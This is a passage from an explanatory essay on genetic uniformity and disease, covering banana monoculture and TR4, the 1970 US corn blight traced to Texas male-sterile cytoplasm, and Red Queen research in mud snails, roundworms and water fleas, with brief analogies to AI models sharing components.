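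The export trade depends on uniform fruit, because boxes of a single variety can all be kept at the same temperatures and ripened on the same schedule. Cavendish also yields up to 60 tonnes per hectare on modern plantations, according to Visualizing the Americas' *Alternatives to “Free Trade” Bananas*. A company that introduced a second variety would have to pay for separate handling and persuade shops to stock it, while its competitors would also benefit from any slowing of the disease.

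The harm from the monoculture builds slowly and falls partly on people other than the exporters. An exporter with an infested farm can abandon it and plant elsewhere, because uncontaminated soil is still abundant, according to Munhoz and colleagues. The farm's neighbours cannot move so easily. Some small growers in Peru have turned to rice and maize, but soil from their fields still reaches nearby banana plots through irrigation canals and on workers' shoes.

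The monoculture worked commercially for the companies. Gros Michel supported a large trade for about seventy years, and Cavendish has now done so for about as long. The disease spread over decades, so the companies had time to find a substitute, and United lost more by delaying the switch than by lacking a replacement. Growers today have less reason for confidence, because no natural variety resistant to TR4 is ready to replace Cavendish in the export market, as Cavendish was ready to replace Gros Michel in 1956.

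Only about 16 per cent of the world's bananas are exported. Farmers grow roughly 1,000 varieties in 50 groups for food, beer and local sale, including Gros Michel, which survives in Latin America. Even so, Cavendish accounts for about half of world production, because many countries also grow it for their own cities. Other clones dominate elsewhere, and Ploetz found that Pisang Awak supplied more than 70 per cent of Thailand's bananas.

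Local diversity has not reliably protected these farmers. Race 1 has driven the dessert banana Silk out of many areas, and TR4 can infect most of the varieties researchers have tested. Ploetz estimated that the susceptible types produce more than 80 per cent of the world's bananas. Suppose each infected plant in a uniform Cavendish field would infect six others. In a field that mixed all the world's varieties at random in their present proportions, it would still infect about 4.8. To bring that number below one, more than five plants in every six would have to resist TR4.

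## The 1970 corn blight in the United States

Banana exporters knew that they depended on one clone, but the uniformity of American corn was less obvious. In the 1960s, growers could choose among many varieties from many seed companies. Nearly all the varieties planted in 1970, however, contained the same few genes, which breeders had spread to save labour and which made the plants vulnerable to one strain of fungus. Understanding Evolution's teaching page *Monoculture and the Irish Potato Famine* is therefore wrong to blame that year's losses on the planting of "a single corn variety".

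### Hybrid seed and the Texas plants

A corn plant has male flowers in a tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears lower down. To make hybrid seed, a company first develops inbred lines by fertilising plants with their own pollen for generations, until the members of each line are nearly identical. It then plants two inbred lines in neighbouring rows and pulls the tassels off one of them before they shed pollen. The detasselled plants can receive pollen only from the other line, so all their seed is hybrid. Hybrids yield much more than their inbred parents. By the end of the 1930s, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), farmers in the Corn Belt, the main growing region in the Midwest, planted only hybrids.

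The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) points out that all the plants of a hybrid made from two inbred lines are genetically identical. A field of such a hybrid is as uniform as a field of one potato variety, although its plants grew from seed.

Removing tassels by hand was slow and expensive, and a seed parent that made no working pollen would not need it. P. C. Mangelsdorf found plants like this at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station in the mid-1930s, according to *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn*, a note in a maize breeders' newsletter. Their sterility came from the cytoplasm, the material around the cell nucleus. Cytoplasm contains mitochondria, small structures that supply the cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own. A seed gets its mitochondria from the egg, so a mother plant passes these genes to all her offspring, whichever plant supplied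 the pollen. The type Mangelsdorf found became known as Texas cytoplasm.

Breeders could put Texas cytoplasm into any inbred line by pollinating a sterile plant with that line, then pollinating each generation of daughters with it. Each cross halved the Texas plant's remaining nuclear genes, so less than 1 per cent was left after seven crosses, but the cytoplasm stayed the same. Farmers still needed pollen in their fields, so companies chose a second parent with a "restorer" gene in its nucleus, which made the hybrid fertile but left the Texas cytoplasm in place.

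Early tests gave little reason for concern. In the 1950s Everett and Loesch measured more than 500 plants of each type and found no significant difference in height or yield between sterile and fertile plants. Only a very preliminary disease test showed a difference, with the sterile plants more susceptible to two other fungi.

By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of American corn had Texas cytoplasm, according to *The Corn Blight Problem*, a paper by Bauer of Purdue University. Browning (1974), in *Diversity*, estimated that it covered about 58 million acres, with more than a trillion plants. Nuclear genes were not especially varied either. According to the National Research Council, hybrids on at least 71 per cent of corn land in 1969 drew on just six inbred lines.

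### A toxin with one target

Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until 1969. The fungus that causes it, now usually called *Bipolaris maydis*, made small spots on leaves and seldom reduced the harvest. A new variant, race T, produced a toxin that was far more harmful to plants with Texas cytoplasm than to other corn.

Comstock found in *Interactions of Corn Tissues with Helminthosporium Blight Fungi* that seedlings with Texas cytoplasm were at least 80 times more sensitive to the toxin than seedlings with normal cytoplasm. The 17 lines with Texas cytoplasm were about equally sensitive, and 45 lines with normal cytoplasm were about equally tolerant. Differences in the lines' nuclear genes had no detectable effect on their response. Radish, tomato and several other species that the fungus does not normally attack tolerated about as much toxin as normal corn did.

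Later work traced the sensitivity to a single mitochondrial gene, T-urf13. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* explains that the gene arose when pieces of two other mitochondrial genes joined, and that most of its sequence comes from a stretch that does not normally code for protein. The resulting protein occurs only in Texas cytoplasm, in the inner mitochondrial membrane. According to *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, the protein forms pores in the membrane when a matching molecule such as the toxin binds to it. The membrane then loses the electrical charge that the mitochondria need to supply energy, and the cell dies.

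The same protein makes the plants male-sterile, although researchers do not know exactly how. Seed companies had therefore spread the weakness by selecting for male sterility.

In the mixed field described earlier, a strain that could infect only one of the ten genotypes soon died out. Suppose instead that farmers plant hundreds of varieties, but 85 to 90 per cent of the plants have Texas cytoplasm. If each infected plant would infect six others in a fully susceptible field, it will still infect between 5.1 and 5.4 in this one. The spread of race T depends on the share of plants with Texas cytoplasm, not on the number of varieties. Counting varieties can therefore overstate a crop's protection when the varieties share a component, and the same may be true of AI models built from shared components.

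Scientists still disagree about how the toxin arose. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, describes race T as a natural mutation. But Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found the toxin genes in ancestral species, which suggests that the genes are ancient. They also note that a second fungus, which causes yellow leaf blight and makes a toxin that exploits the same weakness in Texas corn, appeared at about the same time. A single mutation is hard to reconcile with the appearance of both fungi. More probably, the vast area of Texas corn allowed rare strains that already made such toxins to multiply.

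### From Florida to Ontario in six months

Race T appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. *Altered Harvest* (Doyle, 1985) traces its spread in 1970. The first report came in February from near Belle Glade in southern Florida, and by 18 June the disease covered all of Florida, most of Mississippi and southern Alabama. Wind carried the spores north into the Corn Belt, and by late August the blight had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. The fungus could produce a new generation every ten days, and in warm, wet weather it sometimes destroyed a whole field in that time.

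In July 1970 the official forecast for the corn harvest was 83.1 bushels an acre. Bauer reports that the harvest came to 71.7, a shortfall of about 14 per cent, which he rounds to 15. Bruns puts the cost at a billion dollars. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, estimate a loss of 16 per cent, or about $8 billion in today's dollars. Shike's figure of 25 per cent, in *When the Corn Died*, seems too high, because it implies that a healthy harvest would have been nearly 96 bushels an acre, far above the forecast.

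Drought, which Bauer says was severe in parts of the country, caused some of the shortfall, but the geography suggests that blight caused most of it. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012) compares each county's harvest with its expected yield. Yields were far below expectation in the south-east, where the disease struck first, and stable or higher in the north and west. Dry weather also slowed the fungus in the western Corn Belt, so the national loss might have been larger in a wetter year.

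Prices jumped, and on one Monday in August traders at the Chicago Board of Trade traded a record 193 million bushels of corn. But few Americans went without food. Much of the crop went to livestock, and the country had surplus corn from earlier years and other grains to use instead. Doyle quotes the biologist H. Garrison Wilkes as saying that a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

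### Warnings from the Philippines and Wisconsin

Plant breeders in the Philippines had also imported Texas cytoplasm. Mercado and Jesena reported in a 1961 newsletter that they had begun adding it to local inbred lines in 1958, using a stock from Florida. Within a few years, Philippine researchers found that the leaf blight fungus did much more damage to lines with Texas cytoplasm. Villareal (1963) studied this susceptibility in a master's thesis, *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot*, and scientific journals published reports on it in 1962 and 1965.

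A. L. Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, tested the same inbred lines with Texas and normal cytoplasm in 1963. He found no difference, so he did not publish the results. He had used an American strain of the fungus rather than race T, the strain that exploited the weakness, so his experiment could show only that Texas cytoplasm was safe against the fungus then common in Illinois. Donald Duvick, a breeder at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, wrote in 1965 that nobody had reported a difference in the United States. He suggested that the Philippine environment had aggravated a slight loss of vigour in the plants.

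A closer warning came from Wisconsin. In 1967 the plant pathologist Gayle Worf investigated an unfamiliar leaf disease, which turned out to be yellow leaf blight, on a seed producer's farm. The next year he saw that it had badly damaged the plants with Texas cytoplasm but hardly affected the pollen parents beside them. Worf and his colleague Deane Arny then grew pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm, and only those with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. In the autumn of 1968 Worf told seed producers that they should return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The main distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?"

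Balint-Kurti and Pataky see the epidemic as an unusually unlucky result of an advance that made seed production more efficient, and reject the usual account of a blunder by breeders and seed companies. Hooker also thought the companies had learned of the danger too late to change their methods for the 1970 season. He noted that nuclear genes determine resistance to almost all other crop diseases, so breeders had no particular reason to suspect the cytoplasm.

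This defence is convincing for the years before 1968 but weaker afterwards. Companies grew most of the seed for 1970 in the summer of 1969, so Worf's warning left them one season to act. His evidence concerned a different fungus, and his advice was limited to certain sites, but he had shown that Texas cytoplasm alone could make corn susceptible to a disease. The seed company Funk Brothers noticed in 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable and switched back to an older kind. Farmers in Iowa later sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that company officials had known of the weakness before 1969. The state's supreme court dismissed the class action, and some of the farmers who then sued individually received settlements of court costs.

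### Back to pulling tassels

Seed companies already had the normal-cytoplasm lines they needed to replace the susceptible hybrids. A male-sterile line cannot pollinate itself, so breeders propagate it by crossing it with a fertile line that has the same nuclear genes and normal cytoplasm. With these fertile lines, the companies could make nearly the same hybrids by removing tassels by hand, as they had done before. Bruns dates the return to detasselling to 1971.

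During the winter of 1970–71 companies grew extra seed in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina, but by spring they had enough new resistant seed for only about 23 per cent of the crop. They sent much of it to the South, hoping to stop the fungus from spreading north, and sold susceptible seed in northern and western states that had escaped the worst of the blight. Many Midwestern farmers received blends that were supposedly half resistant. One who found blight in June told a reporter that he could not find the half that was supposed to be healthy. In the illustrative field, a half-and-half blend would cut new infections per case from six to three, which would slow an outbreak but not stop it.

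The fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier in 1971 than it had in 1970, but cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August held it back. In late August less than 20 per cent of the Corn Belt acreage that Bauer's team monitored had moderate or severe infection, and the national yield set a record. Bauer considered weather the most important factor in limiting the blight. A hot, wet July might have brought a second disaster. By 1972 companies had enough resistant seed for everyone.

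Browning describes an earlier, similar epidemic in oats. In 1942 American breeders released Victoria oats, which resisted the main rust diseases and soon covered 98 per cent of Iowa's oat land. A previously unknown fungus then attacked them with a toxin specific to those varieties, causing Victoria blight. Victoria types made up 86 per cent of Iowa's oats in 1947, but in 1948, 95 per cent were from another family, Bond. The switch ended Victoria blight, but new races of rust soon overcame the Bond oats.

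Corn and oats are annual crops, so farmers replace every plant each spring. Changing the cytoplasm of corn also didn't change the grain, the machinery or the customers, while the banana companies took decades to rebuild much of their trade. Breeders in South Africa kept using Texas cytoplasm until an outbreak there in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*.

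### The 1972 report and what followed

The epidemic led to the National Research Council's report *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). In a passage that Doyle quotes, its committee wrote that breeders had redesigned American corn until the plants were "as alike as identical twins". The committee judged that most other major crops were also highly uniform, and it blamed economic and legal pressures. Processors, for example, wanted one kind of crop, and government marketing rules required particular kinds of fruit and vegetables.

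*Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (Duvick, 1984) lists the committee's three recommendations: farmers should widely grow more varieties of each crop, breeders should use more diverse parents, and the government should do more to collect, store and describe the world's disappearing crop diversity.

Browning's group at Iowa State University had already tested one way of using that diversity, by mixing oat lines that were almost identical except that each had a different gene for resistance to crown rust. These mixtures held back the disease even in a long, severe season in Texas, and farmers were growing them on more than half a million acres a year. A similar mixture of corn lines would have failed against race T if every line had carried Texas cytoplasm. Browning thought that corn remained too uniform after the switch to normal cytoplasm, because the switch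 had removed one weakness without broadening the crop's genetic base.

The concentration on a few inbred lines did fall. Doyle reported in 1985 that 43 per cent of corn acreage grew varieties derived from six inbred lines, down from 71 per cent in 1969. Duvick argued that diversity had increased, and only 5 per cent of the corn breeders who replied to his 1981 survey called genetic vulnerability a serious problem. But the National Research Council's 1993 report cites the objection that more varieties need not mean more diversity, because many share the same ancestors.

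These figures are decades old and difficult to update. By 1993 the US Department of Agriculture had stopped recording how much land farmers planted with each variety, and private companies did not publish the pedigrees of their varieties. Anyone can count the corn hybrids on sale, but a high count does not show that the crop is safe from another blight, because many hybrids were also on sale in 1969.

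## New Zealand mud snails and the Red Queen hypothesis

Seed companies made American corn uniform. A clone can make a wild population similarly uniform by reproducing faster than everything else. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts that parasites will then adapt to that clone. Biologists have been testing this idea since the 1980s, especially in New Zealand mud snails, whose clones and sexual females live in the same lakes.

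### Van Valen's law and the puzzle of sex

The Red Queen hypothesis takes its name from a 1973 paper about extinction by the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. He compared how long groups of related species lasted in the fossil record and argued that a group's age made no difference to its chance of dying out. A family of shellfish fifty million years old, for example, would be as likely to vanish in the next million years as a family five million years old. Natural selection has had ten times as long to improve the older family, but Van Valen argued that its competitors, predators and parasites had been improving too, so each species has to keep evolving just to hold its position. He named this idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who makes Alice run until she is exhausted, though neither of them gets anywhere.

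The law is controversial, and *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes doubts about the fossil evidence for it. The broader idea, that conflict between species can keep evolution going even when the climate and landscape stay the same, has lasted better.

The Red Queen explanation of sex grew from an observation J. B. S. Haldane made in 1949, that disease can give an advantage to rare types. In 1978 John Jaenike proposed that this advantage could keep sex going within a population, and W. D. Hamilton developed the argument from 1980 onwards. In Hamilton's account, sex stores resistance genes that are useless at present and keeps trying them in new combinations until the parasites have changed and the genes work again. Van Valen had not used the Red Queen to explain sex, but Graham Bell's book *The Masterpiece of Nature* (1982) attached the name to this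 theory, and many evolutionary biologists now use it mainly in Bell's sense.

### A common clone and a rare one

*Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex* (Lively 2009) describes the simplest version of the theory, in which each parasite genotype can infect only one host genotype. Biologists call this a matching model.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the snails in a lake belong to clone A and 10 per cent to clone B. Half of the parasites can infect only A, and the other half only B. In each generation every snail swallows one parasite, picked at random. A healthy snail leaves three young and an infected snail leaves one, the numbers Lively used in a simulation.

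At the start, half of the snails in each clone fall ill, so both clones average two young and their shares stay the same. The parasites do not do equally well, however. Those that can infect A land in a suitable snail nine times out of ten, and those that can infect B only one time in ten. In the next generation, therefore, 90 per cent of the parasites can infect A. Now 90 per cent of A snails fall ill but only 10 per cent of B snails, so A averages 1.2 young and B averages 2.8. Repeating the same calculation gives these shares:

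| Generation | Snails that belong to clone A | Parasites that can infect clone A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 79% | 99% |
| 4 | 31% | more than 99% |
| 6 | 5% | 97% |
| 7 | 2% | 58% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 12% | less than 0.1% |

The parasites lag behind the snails. By generation 4, fewer than a third of the snails belong to clone A, but almost all the parasites are still the kind that infects A, so A keeps declining. The parasites that infect B take over only when A has become very rare. A then starts to recover, and B, now the common clone, will soon decline in the same way.

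A declined because it was common and recovered because it had become rare, though its genes were never worse than B's. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. The same genotypes repeatedly gain and lose their advantage, whereas in an arms race hosts become steadily more resistant.

The parasites in this example are harsher than most diseases, and milder ones would cause smaller, slower swings. The swings can also end the cycle by wiping out a clone. In a pond of fifty snails, clone A would probably have died out around generation 8, and no later change in the parasites could bring it back.

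This example involves no sex, so extending the argument to sexual females takes another step. Parasites adapted to a clonal female can infect her daughters just as easily, but parasites that did best on a sexual female may fail against her more varied daughters. Lively simulated competition between the two types by releasing a clone into a sexual population. Without parasites, the clone quickly eliminated the sexual hosts. With virulent parasites, it spread and then declined. In one run it died out, and in another it survived at fluctuating numbers alongside the sexual population.

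### Males, ducks and a sterilising worm

In a chapter called *Contrasting the Ecological Hypotheses*, Lively recalls that he was in New Zealand looking for an animal that could switch between sexual and asexual reproduction. He found the mud snail in the index of Bell's book, with a reference to a 1970 dissertation by Mike Winterbourn, whose office was down the hall. The snails turned out not to switch, because each female is either sexual or clonal for life. This makes them more useful for testing the theory, since the two kinds compete as separate lines.

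About a dozen species of parasitic flatworm infect the snails. The most common, *Microphallus*, lives as an adult in the intestines of ducks and does them no obvious harm. Its eggs sink to the lake bed in duck droppings, and snails swallow them while grazing on algae. Biologists assume that the larva then burrows into the snail's gut, and that the snail kills the larva if its immune system recognises it. Otherwise the larva multiplies, and within three months hundreds of cysts fill most of the shell and consume the snail's reproductive organs. The snail survives but can no longer breed, and the worm completes its life cycle only if a duck eats the snail. The worm sterilises up to 80 per cent of the snails in some places and is absent from others.

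In 1987 Lively published a first comparison of snail populations from different lakes and streams. Clonal mothers bear daughters, so the share of males in a sample is a rough measure of how much of the population is sexual. Lively found a larger share of males where more snails carried worms. Other theories of sex fitted less well. If sex were useful mainly because surroundings change unpredictably, sexual snails should have been more common in streams than in lakes, which are more stable, but they were more common in lakes.

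Lively then sampled 62 lakes, in a study published in 1992. All-female, clonal populations were more common where infection was low, and sexual populations where it was high. The share of sexual snails was not related to population density, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that clones dominate where snails are too sparse to find mates easily. Lively and Kayla King later found the same link between sex and infection in streams.

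A survey like this cannot show what causes what. Field data count against one possible explanation, that clonal populations have few worms because clones resist them better. Males are no more heavily infected than females, and clones are on average no more resistant than sexual females. But lakes with many worms may differ from lakes with few in ways that nobody measured.

In Lake Alexandrina, on the dry side of the Southern Alps, Jukka Jokela found that about 90 per cent of the snails at the shallow margins were sexual, but fewer than 10 per cent of those in the vegetation five to six metres down, although no barrier separates them. The team then watched where the ducks fed, using small buoys to mark the depth of the water. Dabbling ducks fed in less than two metres of water and diving ducks mainly in one to three metres, and none fed at the depth where the clones lived.

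A worm inside a deep-water snail is therefore unlikely to reach a duck, which it must do to reproduce. Most worms in each generation come from parents that infected shallow-water snails, so they should adapt to those snails even though their eggs may sink anywhere. Jokela and Lively tested this by exposing both groups of snails to worms from the lake. Worms collected at either depth infected the shallow-water snails much more readily. Depth affects more than the presence of ducks, but few other explanations would account for this result.

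### Tracking clones over the years

If the Red Queen hypothesis is right, the worms should respond to changes in how common each clone is, after a delay. In *Host-Parasite Coevolution* (1998), Dybdahl and Lively looked for this pattern over five years. Each summer they identified the clones in a random sample of snails from one population and among the infected snails in the same collection, concentrating on four common clones.

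Dybdahl and Lively found that when a clone became more common between two summers, its share of the infected snails tended to rise a year later. They found no significant relationship between the two changes over the same period, although there would have been one if *Microphallus* simply infected clones in proportion to their numbers. When they exposed snails to the worm in the laboratory, the four clones that had recently been common caught it significantly more often than 40 clones that had been rare throughout the five years.

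In *Parasite adaptation to locally common host genotypes* (2000), Lively and Dybdahl tested whether common clones are simply more susceptible to infection. They exposed snails to worms from the snails' own lake and from elsewhere. Local worms infected locally common clones significantly more often than rare ones, but distant worms showed no significant difference. If the common clones were more susceptible in general, both groups of worms should have infected them more often. More likely, the local worms had adapted to the clones they met most often.

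Koskella and Lively (2009), in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*, tested this process in laboratory populations, some with the worm and some without. The snail genotype that was most common at the start declined only where the worm was present. It also became more susceptible to the worms that were evolving alongside it. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the populations were designed to differ only in whether they had parasites.

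In *The maintenance of sex, clonal dynamics, and host-parasite coevolution* (2009), Jokela, Dybdahl and Lively followed a natural population in which sexual snails and clones competed. They report that in two different habitats, clones that were rare at the start almost completely replaced the most common ones within seven to ten years. The clones that crashed had become more susceptible to worms from their own lake but not to worms from elsewhere. Sexual snails persisted throughout. As the hypothesis predicts, no clone kept its early lead long enough to take over, though it was largely other clones that replaced the successful ones.

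*Biomphalaria pfeifferi*, a snail that carries the worm that causes the human disease schistosomiasis, usually fertilises its own eggs, so some genotypes recur many times. *Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population* (2025) reports that in Kenya, 52.4 per cent of snails with a repeated genotype had the worm, compared with 19.3 per cent of snails whose genotype appeared only once. This suggests that being common makes a genotype more vulnerable to infection, but the gap may have other causes. Snails of a longer-lived genotype would turn up more often in a sample and would also have had more time to become infected.

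### Worms that fertilise themselves

Snails breed too slowly for biologists to watch many generations evolve, so Levi Morran and colleagues at Indiana University turned to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm whose hermaphrodites can fertilise their own eggs or mate with a male. In an experiment published in 2011 and described by the science writer Zimmer, the team altered some worms so they could only fertilise themselves and others so they could only mate. They then raised populations for 30 generations. Some lived with *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill a worm within a day of being swallowed, and the bacteria evolved alongside the worms. The team gave others an unchanging strain of the bacterium, and a control group had none.

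The self-fertilising populations that faced evolving bacteria died out within 20 generations, while those that faced the fixed strain survived. In later tests, the bacteria that had evolved with self-fertilising worms had become much deadlier, while worms that always mated suffered far fewer deaths from the bacteria that had evolved with them.

Morran's team also used ordinary worms, which mated in only about 20 per cent of their reproduction. Without *Serratia*, they continued to mate rarely. With the fixed strain, they mated more often for a while, then returned to roughly their original rate. With evolving bacteria, mating became their usual way to reproduce. The comparison with the fixed strain shows that a deadly disease kept mating frequent only if the disease itself kept changing.

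The self-fertilising worms, which Zimmer calls asexual, still make eggs and sperm and reshuffle their genes, so they are not clones. If a worm carries two different variants of a gene, on average half of its offspring inherit only one of them. Each generation of selfing therefore halves the share of genes with two variants, and after ten generations less than 0.1 per cent of the original share remains. The line becomes almost uniform, like a clone, and an evolving parasite can adapt to it in the same way. But a clone keeps both variants, whereas selfing can expose harmful variants that a working copy had masked. That alone cannot explain the extinctions, because selfing populations survived the fixed strain, but it may have left the worms less able to cope with increasingly deadly bacteria.

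The result also depends on the parasite. In two experiments, Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) let *C. elegans* evolve alongside another bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*. They report in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* that the frequency of males fell and then remained stable, the reverse of what Morran's team had seen. The bacterium harmed males more than hermaphrodites. Mating requires males, so if a disease harms males most, the hosts may do better with fewer of them even if varied offspring would help.

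### Parasites from old mud

None of the snail studies could compare today's parasites with those of twenty years ago, but water fleas, tiny freshwater crustaceans of the genus *Daphnia*, make this possible. They clone themselves for much of the year and also produce sexual eggs that can lie dormant in mud for decades. *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that sterilises them, leaves spores that last as long.

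Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), took two cores of mud from a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium. The deepest mud they used was up to 39 years old. They cut the cores into two-centimetre layers, each covering about two to four years, then hatched water fleas and revived parasitic bacteria from them. They exposed the water fleas from each layer to bacteria from the same layer, the layer below (their past) and the layer above (their future).

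On average, bacteria from the same layer infected 65 per cent of the water fleas, while bacteria from the past infected 55 per cent and those from the future 57 per cent. The parasites were therefore best at infecting the hosts of their own time, and they soon lost that ability as the hosts changed. If the bacteria had simply been getting better at infecting water fleas, those from the future should have infected the most.

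The differences were modest and not entirely consistent. Same-layer bacteria did better than past bacteria in 10 of 13 comparisons, and better than future bacteria in 11. The pattern was clear in the experiment that used three bacterial samples from each layer, but the experiment that used one sample per layer showed no significant overall effect, possibly because single samples vary so much.

A matching model helped to explain the size of the effect. In the simulations, bacteria from a few generations in the future infected hosts best, because parasites lag behind the hosts they are adapting to. But each layer of mud mixed 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. When the researchers averaged the simulated results over a similar period, bacteria from the same time as the hosts infected them best, as in the real data. Averaging over longer periods made the cycle disappear. An earlier study at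 another site had compared hosts and parasites one year apart and found no sign of coevolution, but a study can easily miss it if the time between samples is wrong.

Over the decades recorded in the mud, the share of hosts that the bacteria could infect did not rise, but later bacteria produced more spores and reduced the water fleas' fertility more severely. The pond therefore showed both a cycle and a one-way escalation. Brockhurst and colleagues expect such mixtures to be common. They distinguish cycles like those in the matching model from arms races, in which one improved variant after another spreads through the whole population and reduces its diversity. Only the cycles reliably give rare genotypes an advantage.

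The Belgian study showed that parasites adapted as their hosts changed, but not that sexual offspring did better. *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* (Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley, 2016) tested whether they did. The researchers collected female water fleas carrying sexual eggs from a pond in the Scottish Borders, raised a clonal line from each of 21 mothers, and compared it with daughters hatched from the same mother's sexual eggs. They exposed both kinds of offspring to bacteria from the pond, some collected the same summer and some a year later.

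The first bacteria infected the clonal and sexual offspring at similar rates, but bacteria from the following year infected 46 per cent of the clonal offspring and only 15 per cent of the sexual ones. In one year the bacteria had evolved to infect the mothers' genotypes without becoming more infectious in general. The comparison is partly artificial, because only the sexual eggs survive the winter in British ponds, so clones would not normally meet the next year's bacteria. But it shows how much protection reshuffled genes can provide within a single generation.

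### How severe must the parasites be?

This protection can explain sex only if it offsets the reproductive disadvantage of sex. Suppose that clones would otherwise multiply twice as fast as sexual snails. If a worm sterilises every snail it infects and infects no sexual snails, clones lose this advantage only when half of them are infected. If a fifth of the sexual snails are infected too, the share of clones rises to 60 per cent. A parasite that halves its host's fertility would have to infect every clone and no sexual snails to cancel the advantage, and a milder parasite could never do so by itself.

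The same calculation can be applied to the *Daphnia* results. *Pasteuria* sterilises the water fleas it infects, so after a year of parasite evolution 85 per cent of the sexual offspring could still have bred, against 54 per cent of the clonal offspring. That gives sex an advantage of about 1.6 to one, which would nearly offset the 1.64-fold disadvantage implied by the sex ratio of adult mud snails, but not a twofold one.

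Many parasites harm their hosts much less than *Microphallus* or *Pasteuria* do. In *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) studied *C. elegans* and bacteria and found that parasites maintained mating only when they were highly virulent. *Microphallus* and *Serratia* are both extreme cases, and biologists chose them partly for that reason, so results with them do not show that ordinary infections could maintain sex in oaks or sparrows.

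Sarah Otto and Scott Nuismer made the best-known theoretical objection in *Species interactions and the evolution of sex* (2004). They modelled many kinds of interaction between species and found that a gene that made its carriers reproduce sexually more often usually did not spread. They concluded that the Red Queen can favour sex in certain circumstances but cannot by itself explain why sex is so common.

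The difficulty is that sex breaks up successful combinations of genes. Parents that survive to breed tend to carry combinations that resisted recent parasites, so breaking them up helps the offspring only if the parasites have changed enough to turn a good combination into a bad one. If the old combination still works, a mother does better to pass it on intact. For parasites to favor sex, they must therefore be harsh and change within a generation or so of their hosts' success, because in a slower cycle sex mostly breaks up combinations that still work.

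There are several replies. Parasites often have short generations and can adapt quickly, as the Scottish bacteria did in a year. The biologist Aneil Agrawal pointed out in 2006 that the young often live near their mother and catch the parasites that infected her, so differing from her is especially useful. Otto and Nuismer studied a gene that slightly raises or lowers the amount of sex, whereas in New Zealand wholly sexual females compete with wholly clonal ones. A clone that parasites have just adapted to may lose badly to sexual females, even where a small increase in the amount of sex would bring no advantage.

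A harder objection to answer is that a rare clone escapes parasites just as a rare sexual genotype does, so parasites should favour a varied mixture of clones as well as sex. Brockhurst and colleagues cite field studies of asexual invertebrates in which populations with more infection also contained more distinct clones. In Jokela's lake too, new clones replaced the ones that crashed. If mutation keeps supplying clones, a population might eventually get nearly all the variety it needs without sex.

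Robert Howard and Lively offered an answer in *Parasitism, mutation accumulation and the maintenance of sex* (1994), which simulated populations where clones faced parasites and also accumulated harmful mutations that they could not remove by recombination. Together, parasites and mutations kept sex stable against repeated invasions by clones, even when neither was harmful enough to do so alone. Parasites repeatedly reduce a clone to small numbers, and harmful mutations build up faster in a small population, so each clone tends to come back weaker. In *A pluralist approach to sex and recombination* (1999), Stuart West, Lively and Andrew Read argued that biologists should stop looking for a single cause of sex. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a combination of causes can fit many results that would have counted against one of them alone.

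### Rare types and the survival of sex

The phrase "Red Queen hypothesis" covers two claims that people often conflate. The first is that parasites do more harm to common genotypes than to rare ones. The second is that this disadvantage explains why most animals and plants still reproduce sexually. The first can be true without the second, and it is the one that matters for copied minds, since they don't reproduce sexually.

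Surveys, long-term field records and experiments on animals as different as snails, roundworms and crustaceans provide strong evidence that parasites penalise common genotypes. Genetic evidence covers much longer periods. Ebert and Fields (2020) report that studies in many organisms attribute the great variety of plant resistance genes, and of the genes that vertebrates use to recognise infections, to coevolution with parasites. Some variants of disease-related genes are older than the species that carry them. *Long-term balancing selection for pathogen resistance maintains trans-species polymorphisms* (2024) reports that some *Daphnia* lineages that separated millions of years ago still share such variants. Chance alone would normally have eliminated one variant or the other long ago, so selection has probably been protecting whichever became rare.

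Even so, common types do not always suffer. Auld and colleagues cite a study of wild garlic in which common genotypes did better than rare ones and sexual offspring did worse than clonal ones. Rarity also did not protect potato varieties that lacked resistance to blight in 1840s Ireland.

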